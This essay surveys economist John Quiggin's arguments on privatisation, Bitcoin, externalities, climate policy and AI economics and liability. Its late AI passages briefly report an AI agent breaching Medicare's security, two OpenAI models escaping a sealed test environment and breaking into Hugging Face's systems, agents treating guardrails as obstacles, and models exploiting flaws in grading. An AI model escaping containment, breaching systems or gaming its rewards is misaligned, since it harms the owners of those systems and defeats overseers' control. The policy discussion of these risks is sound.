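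Several critics thought Quiggin had picked easy opponents. Savage and Wiblin (2011), in *Tilting at Zombies*, wrote that he had refuted some weak arguments for market liberalism without addressing all the strong ones, and a post on the free-market site Econlib accused him of caricature. The political scientist Daniel Drezner thought Quiggin applied a double standard, treating the 2008 crisis as fatal to market liberalism but the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s as mistakes that Keynesians could learn from. Quiggin (2010), in *First bank of the living dead*, called this a rather unfair account of his argument. He did say elsewhere that returning to postwar Keynesianism would not be enough. But market liberals can also claim to have learned from their mistakes, so he needs a reason to believe one side and not the other.

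Quiggin replied briefly to Williamson's long review, saying he didn't think it engaged with his argument at any point. That is unfair, because the review's passages on efficiency and DSGE do engage with it.

### Privatisation and the equity premium

Governments often sell public firms to pay off debt. In a draft of the privatisation chapter in *Bookblogging*, Quiggin (2010) wrote that this makes financial sense only if the sale price exceeds what the firm is worth in continued public ownership.

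Suppose a public firm earns $80 million a year for ever. A buyer who requires an 8 per cent return will pay $1,000 million for it. If the government uses the money to repay debt on which it pays 4 per cent, it saves $40 million a year in interest but gives up $80 million a year in earnings, so the public loses $40 million a year.

The buyer may run the firm better. If bidders expect to double its profits to $160 million, competition could push the price up to $2,000 million, and the government would then save $80 million in interest and break even. In general, for the government to break even, the buyer must multiply profits by its required return divided by the government's interest rate, and bidders must compete hard enough to pay for the whole improvement.

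The calculation depends on the gap between 8 and 4 per cent. Part of that gap is the equity premium, the extra average return that shares earn over government bonds. The premium has historically been much larger than standard theories of risk can explain, which economists call the equity premium puzzle.

Defenders of privatisation say that the bond rate leaves out the cost of risk. Lenders accept 4 per cent because taxpayers will repay them even if the firm does badly. The firm's profits are just as risky under public ownership, but taxpayers bear the risk without being paid for it. If 8 per cent is the right return for that risk, the firm is worth $1,000 million to the public too, and the public loses nothing by selling it at that price.

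Quiggin agrees that taxpayers bear the risk, but argues that it costs them much less than the equity premium suggests. He developed this argument with Simon Grant in papers such as *Public Investment and the Risk Premium for Equity* (2003). It depends on why the premium is so high. If share markets work well, the premium measures the true cost of risk and the defenders are right. If the premium is high because markets spread risk badly, a government can do better by spreading losses over all taxpayers, including people who own no shares, and by borrowing in a recession and repaying in a boom. Quiggin illustrated the possible gain in *The equity premium and the mixed economy* (2004), where he argued that the observed premium implies that a dollar of returns in a recession is worth two in a boom.

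In *Noise Trader Risk and the Political Economy of Privatization* (2001), Grant and Quiggin explored how markets might fail because of "noise traders", who buy and sell on rumour or mood. Their trading causes price swings unrelated to a firm's earnings, so shareholders want a higher return. Taxpayers don't face those swings when they own a firm whose shares aren't traded. In *The Risk Premium for Equity* (2006), Grant and Quiggin compared the main explanations for why shares have returned so much more than bonds. They found that the explanations involving worse market failure support more intervention.

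Economists still disagree about whether the premium should apply to public spending. *Social discounting and the equity premium*, a review written mainly for government officials, describes a 40-year divide over the question. It notes that on conventional analysis the cost of this kind of risk to the public is usually trivial, which supports Quiggin's case. In 2009 he wrote that the financial crisis had made the case for market failure overwhelming. The crisis did make it harder to believe that markets price risk well. But it also left Ireland's government with bank losses it could not cover, and a government that can't borrow cheaply in a slump loses much of its advantage over private shareholders.

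Quiggin said in 2004 that evidence from actual sales, rather than theory, had convinced him. In most cases the interest saved was less than any reasonable estimate of the earnings lost. Governments that had a firm valued for sale but kept it were usually better off too. When a reader asked whether public firms might owe their earnings to tax breaks or protected monopolies, Quiggin replied that he had allowed for both. These comparisons show that governments lost income by selling, but not whether that income was worth the risk, because they put no price on risk.

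Quiggin favours a mixed economy, with some firms public and others private. Cheap capital matters most in businesses that need a lot of it, such as electricity and water networks, and regulation leaves less room there for entrepreneurs anyway. It matters little in a shop, and Queensland's state-owned butchers of the 1920s failed. He sees no case for public ownership of firms that owners run with their own money. Williamson found this chapter the most conventional in the book. He objected only that Quiggin's opponent, who wants private firms to make all the major decisions, is more extreme than even Milton Friedman was.

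### Bitcoin

In April 2013 Quiggin presented Bitcoin as a new counterexample to the efficient markets hypothesis in a *National Interest* article, "The Bitcoin Bubble and a Bad Hypothesis". According to the hypothesis, an asset's price is the best estimate of the income or services it will provide. Unlike a share, which pays dividends, a bitcoin earns nothing, so people will hold it only if they expect its price to keep rising. The hypothesis rules out this kind of bubble, in which a price rises for ever with no earnings behind it. He expected bitcoins to end up worthless but would not say when. In October 2015, writing for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, he called Bitcoin a collective delusion and hoped it would end soon.

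A bitcoin cost less than $100 when the first article appeared and about $240 at the time of the second. The price reached almost $69,000 in November 2021, lost about three-quarters of that within a year, and then climbed above $126,000 in October 2025. In February 2026 it fell below $70,000. Even then, a bitcoin bought in October 2015 was worth more than 200 times its purchase price.

Quiggin's prediction that bitcoin's price will fall to zero has done badly so far. A higher price does not weaken his argument against efficient markets, because if a bitcoin is really worth nothing, the higher price is a bigger mistake. But he gave no date for the fall, which makes his prediction very hard to refute, and he made the same complaint about the claims of those who defend efficient markets.

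Williamson's review suggests a different answer. Banknotes pay no income either, and people value them because other people will accept them. Monetary economists call this a bubble but don't consider it irrational. Bitcoin might work the same way, although governments accept their own money for taxes and few people buy groceries with bitcoins. The disagreement is about whether it is useful to hold wealth in a form that no government issues. If it is, Bitcoin has some value, which weakens Quiggin's example, but nobody has a good way of working out what that value is.

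### Economics in Two Lessons

Quiggin's other objection to Bitcoin was that computers use electricity to create new coins, and generating that electricity causes pollution. Whoever runs the computers pays for the power but not for the damage. Costs of this kind are central to his book *Economics in Two Lessons* (2019), an answer to *Economics in One Lesson* (1946) by the American journalist Henry Hazlitt.

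Hazlitt's lesson was to look at a policy's effects on everyone, not only the obvious ones. His best-known example, borrowed from the French writer Frédéric Bastiat, is a broken shop window. The repair makes work for a glazier, but the shopkeeper would otherwise have spent the money on a suit, so the tailor loses what the glazier gains. Quiggin restates this in terms of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when a choice is made. His first lesson, which he shares with Hazlitt, is that market prices reflect the opportunity costs individuals face. His second is that they don't reflect all the opportunity costs society faces.

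Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coal-fired power station produces a megawatt-hour of electricity for $50, and that the carbon dioxide released does $60 of damage. A customer who pays $50 covers less than half the real cost of $110, and will use too much electricity. Quiggin wants governments to correct the price, for example by taxing emissions.

Unemployment is another case. Hazlitt's story works if the glazier was already busy. In a deep recession he may have been idle, and then society gives up little when someone hires him, although his wage is the same. Quiggin argues that society therefore gives up less for useful public works in a slump than their price suggests. This partly answers Williamson, who had asked why Quiggin applied ordinary ideas about market failure to public ownership but not to recessions.

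A follower of Hazlitt can accept the second lesson and still doubt that governments will put things right. The Cato reviewer of *Zombie Economics* had already argued that Quiggin trusts powerful governments to use their power well, and that such governments are dangerous whether or not special interests control them. An uncorrected price is a reason to look for a remedy, but the government's remedy may be no better than the problem. Quiggin's own experience advising a government on carbon emissions gives these doubts some support.

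### Leaving the Climate Change Authority

In 2012 Quiggin joined the Climate Change Authority, an independent body that advises Australia's federal government. In 2016 the Authority recommended an emissions intensity scheme for electricity, in which the government sets a standard for emissions per unit of power and generators that exceed it must buy credits from cleaner ones. Quiggin supported the majority, while two members dissented because they thought the Authority's proposals too weak. That December, Malcolm Turnbull's government said it would consider such a scheme, but ruled it out within days when members of its own side objected.

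Quiggin resigned in March 2017, at about the same time as another member, the energy economist Danny Price. He complained that the government had ignored the Authority's advice despite wide support for it from business and environmental groups. He blamed right-wing opponents of climate science in the government and the media, and said Turnbull had chosen to score political points instead of resisting them.

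The government did not change course. In October 2017 it proposed a National Energy Guarantee, which would have required electricity retailers to meet emissions and reliability targets without an explicit carbon price. Turnbull dropped the emissions target in August 2018 after a revolt in his party, and lost the prime ministership within the week.

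## His views on artificial intelligence: growth, jobs, liability and regulation

Quiggin's view of artificial intelligence (AI) rests on an economic argument he made in 2005 while reading Ray Kurzweil's book on the Singularity. Kurzweil predicted that computers would equal and then far surpass the human mind and, with help from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, make people immortal. Quiggin found most of this unconvincing. He doubted Kurzweil on biotechnology because Kurzweil claimed that taking a vast number of pills each day had kept his own biological age at 40 for 15 years, but the dust jacket showed a man in his early fifties.

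Quiggin took seriously Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, which implies a roughly thousandfold increase in computing power over twenty years. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), he considered two possible results. People might go on using computers for much the same things, very fast and almost free. Computing would then add less and less to economic growth, and since productivity growth elsewhere had been slowing for decades, the economy might end up nearly stationary. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with photography and music, and each would start improving as fast as computers did. Quiggin estimated that progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990. A few years of progress at that rate across the whole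 economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

### Cheap computing and the knife-edge

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If this elasticity, e, is constant, the quantity people buy at price p is proportional to p^(−e), and their spending is proportional to p^(1−e). If the price halves every two years for twenty years, it falls 1,024-fold. Spending then quadruples if e is 1.2, stays the same if e is 1, and drops to a quarter if e is 0.8.

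Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because computing's share of the economy holds steady only if the elasticity is very close to one. He suggested that it might be, because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each further step in accuracy takes exponentially more computation. In 2005 he guessed that the elasticity was a bit above one, since information technology had taken a growing share of investment but still drove only a small part of the economy. A commenter called vinc thought this understated computing's growth. Computing had gone from a couple of huge government machines in the 1940s to people's cars and phones, which looked to him like exponential growth from a tiny base.

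In the full review, posted eight days later, Quiggin described the Singularity as science fiction for now. But unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he did not rule out that information technology could spread through large parts of the economy and produce unprecedented growth. Even a small probability of this, he wrote, would make a big difference to expected returns on investment and was worth planning for.

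Quiggin reposted the review twice in late 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) added a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, as something 20 years away. He had been reading a discussion of AI and growth between the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas and realised he had already sketched the analysis. He used AI, "in its role as improved Google", to find the piece, and was surprised at how old it was.

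In the second repost, six weeks later, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asked whether demand would grow fast enough to deliver the revenue expected by the hyperscalers, the companies spending most on AI and data centres. If super-intelligent agents arrive, he wrote, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise it will radically transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. Society would still benefit a good deal, but investors would lose most of their money and the data-centre boom would come to a "shuddering halt". He thought this second outcome looked a bit more plausible, but said no one could tell for sure.

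### Will the investors get their money back?

Quiggin's evidence was a chart published two days earlier. In *Chart of the Day*, Kedrosky (2026) wrote that spending on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, was flatlining and that the elasticity of demand was falling ever closer to zero. Kedrosky was wrong about elasticity. The data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), OpenRouter's measure of elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39 per cent and spending barely changed, which implies an elasticity of about one, whereas with an elasticity of zero token use wouldn't have risen.

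Flat spending is still bad news for anyone who borrowed to build a data centre, so Quiggin's interpretation holds despite the mistake. But four weeks is a short period to judge from. Spending on OpenRouter in mid-November was 7.6 times its early January level, and the figures exclude subscriptions and purchases made directly from AI companies.

Other figures look better for investors. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) used data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing that its customers' token use had risen 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold. He put the elasticity at 4.3, though his volume and spending figures imply about 2.8, which is still far above one. He also noted that revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

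None of these ratios isolates the effect of price, because the models were improving in the same months and people would have bought more of them even at constant prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) made preliminary estimates of short-run price elasticities and found them to be just above one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found demand inelastic overall, although people used some very cheap models for far more tasks. Quiggin's question is about the long run, when the elasticity is probably higher because firms have had time to reorganise their work around the technology.

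Economists are divided too. FitzGerald (2026), in *I've done some sums*, finds it hard to see how AI can deliver a return for investors. Fortune (2026) reported that spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by over 90 per cent since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action", after the Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal.

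In an earlier post, *Not so deep thoughts about Deep AI*, Quiggin wrote that projections of a massive increase in data centres' electricity demand were already dying, and that the share prices of most of the largest American technology companies would fall. The data-centre boom was still going in November 2026, when Tunguz reported that rents for AI chips at specialist cloud companies had risen 48 per cent in a year.

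Rising spending wouldn't guarantee profits either. Chris, a reader of the 2005 review, argued that faster technical progress need not raise returns to investors, because competitors would erode each firm's advantage more quickly. Quiggin now makes a similar argument. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, a *Guardian* column, Quiggin (2026) observed that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only "a year or so" behind the leading models. He thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might become like email, essential to many people but not a source of profit.

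The gap now seems smaller than he thought. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that it was about three months. This supports Quiggin's case, because a company has less time to recover the cost of a model before a cheap rival matches it. Yet many buyers still pay for the best models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, but *State of AI* found heavy use of expensive models that were clearly better or that users trusted more.

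### Productivity and faster research

Quiggin opened his *Guardian* column with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, Quiggin sees much the same pattern, with a stock market boom, huge investment and very little productivity growth. Investment on that scale can inflate growth figures for a while, because a new data centre counts towards output whether or not anyone ends up needing it. But computers had been around for 40 years when Solow made his remark, and they did bring real productivity gains in the 1990s, after the internet arrived, so four years is too soon to write AI off. Quiggin stresses, though, that those gains were short-lived.

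Productivity statistics would be slow to show a change that had started inside the AI companies. In 2005 one of Quiggin's commenters, Brett Bellmore, argued that the intelligence of human engineers limits technological progress, which would speed up sharply only once AI tools could improve themselves. There is now some evidence of this, as the independent evaluator METR (November 2026) found that AI research at Anthropic was getting faster.

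This is a problem for the elasticity argument, which is about how much more people will buy for a given fall in prices. If AI speeds up its own improvement, the product changes as well as the price. Past demand for computing is a poor guide to demand for a machine that can do jobs no computer could do before.

Quiggin could reply that AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, the two fields he already concedes. Another of his 2005 commenters, paul, cited Amdahl's Law, by which speeding up the easy parts of a job helps little if the hard parts take as long as ever. Laboratories may double their pace without hospitals or building sites getting any faster. Earlier technologies had this uneven effect, a precedent Quiggin cites in his November repost alongside Kedrosky's chart. The precedent is a reasonable starting point, but it gets weaker with each new kind of work the models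 learn to do.

### Job cuts at four Australian companies

The *Guardian* column responded to large job cuts at National Australia Bank (NAB), the airline Qantas and two software firms, Canva and Atlassian. Quiggin denied that the cuts were the start of a "job apocalypse". NAB said AI had played no role, and he believed it. The bank has announced a mass sacking in most years since 2010, yet its total employment has not changed, because it hires people when it needs them and sacks them when that is profitable.

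Qantas was moving 850 jobs to India and said AI would eventually do the work. Quiggin considered this simple offshoring, and asked why the airline would bother setting up an operation overseas if it was about to automate the jobs. One possible answer is that automation may be some years off, and ending a contract with an Indian supplier could be easier than making Australian staff redundant later.

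He thought the software firms had more to worry about. Canva sells subscriptions to easy-to-use graphic design software, but anyone who wants a poster can now have an AI model make one in seconds, and many people will settle for the result even if it looks like "AI slop". Atlassian is safer in his view, because its products organise projects and data across a whole company, and individual workers using AI piecemeal are unlikely to replace that. Both firms face the risk that customers will stop buying their products, which can eliminate jobs even if AI never does the employees' work.

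Quiggin makes a good case about NAB and Qantas, but four companies are too few to show what is happening to employment. Announced sackings may also be the wrong measure, because a firm can use AI to avoid hiring graduates without sacking anyone.

### Who pays when an agent does damage

In September 2026 the *Guardian* reported that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, had breached the computer security of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Quiggin (2026), in *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’*, compared the reaction with the response to recent telephone outages that had left many Australians unable to reach emergency services. People blamed the telephone companies, Telstra and Optus, for those outages, not the computers. He thinks talk of "rogue agents" revives an excuse from the 1960s, when "the computer made a mistake"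 was a routine way of shifting blame.

Quiggin holds that either the person who typed the prompt or the company that produced the software made the mistake, and that whoever made it should pay. If nobody can work out which, he thinks liability should be joint and several, meaning that each is liable for the whole loss. If an AI agent does $1 million of damage, for example, the victim could recover the full amount from either the user or the company, but not from both, and the two could then divide the cost between them. Few users have a million dollars, so the company would usually pay.

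Quiggin expects this to change what companies build. Programmers can usually find the bug in an ordinary program, but nobody can inspect the hundreds of billions of numbers in a large AI model and work out why it did something. He also thinks it naive to rely on "guardrails", because a program given a task is meant to get around obstacles and will treat external constraints as more obstacles. In most cases, he argues, companies will have to give up some of the abilities that make agents useful, such as logging in with passwords or making payments. He would welcome the resulting slowdown in data centre growth for both environmental and economic reasons.

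A case from July 2026 fits his argument. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), which rejects the OpenAI head's claim, describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Under Quiggin's rule this would be an easy case, because OpenAI was both the user and the producer. But it also raises a doubt about his remedy of taking away passwords, because the models got past a different constraint, the sealed environment.

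Open-weight models are a harder case for Quiggin. A user may run one on their own machine, using software from a foreign developer whom an Australian court can't easily reach. If liability makes the leading companies remove features, some customers will switch to a model that still has them and is only a few months behind. The user would remain liable but usually can't pay.

### Red flags and speed limits

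The investor Marc Andreessen has compared people who want to slow AI down to the lawmakers who passed Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Quiggin notes in *The red flag (not that one)* (John Q, 2026) that Parliament passed those laws for steam traction engines, mainly because the engines might frighten horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz had built his first petrol car. When Parliament repealed the rest in 1896, England had at most a few dozen cars.

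The later history fits Quiggin's argument better. Britain set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, soon raised it to 20, and abolished it in 1931 because drivers largely ignored it. In 1934, when barely one household in ten owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year Parliament set a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, and this time the police enforced it. Deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year, though Britain also made driving tests compulsory in 1935, so the speed limit may not explain the whole fall. After decades of further measures, annual deaths are below 2,000, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by around 99 per cent.

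Quiggin concludes that governments can't eliminate the risks of AI but can reduce them while keeping the most important benefits. He says they should listen to people harmed by technologies they didn't choose, and disregard the self-interested advice of men like Andreessen. He doesn't say what the AI equivalent of a speed limit would be, but his liability rule is the closest thing he has proposed.

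The first commenter, Alex SL, accepted the comparison with cars but drew a gloomier lesson from it. Cars still kill huge numbers of people despite seat belts and speed limits, and people have rebuilt cities around them. Similarly, he expects AI to save individuals an hour here and there while slop, fraud and plagiarism overwhelm research, teaching and the web.

People have made roads safer partly by learning from deaths. Britain could count its casualties in 1934 and change the law in 1935. Some AI researchers fear an accident that would leave no such opportunity. They include Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. Both have warned that people may lose control of AI. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to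 exploit flaws in the grading.

Quiggin ended his October column by saying there was no reason to fear that AI would "accidentally cause a nuclear holocaust or even drain our bank accounts". He meant only the uses he considers benign, which are search, summaries, translation and coding. He is probably right about the first three. Coding is a strange inclusion, because coding agents run commands on real computers and AI companies use them to speed up their own research.

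Quiggin and Christiano have a similar worry that a program will pursue its task in ways nobody intended. Quiggin treats the resulting harm as something a court can put a dollar value on. That may be right for a breach of Medicare's website, but no company could pay for the kind of disaster Christiano fears, so the threat of damages would do less to prevent it. Quiggin's own work supports more caution. In 2005 he thought even a small chance of explosive growth was worth planning for, and he and Simon Grant later defended a version of the precautionary principle.
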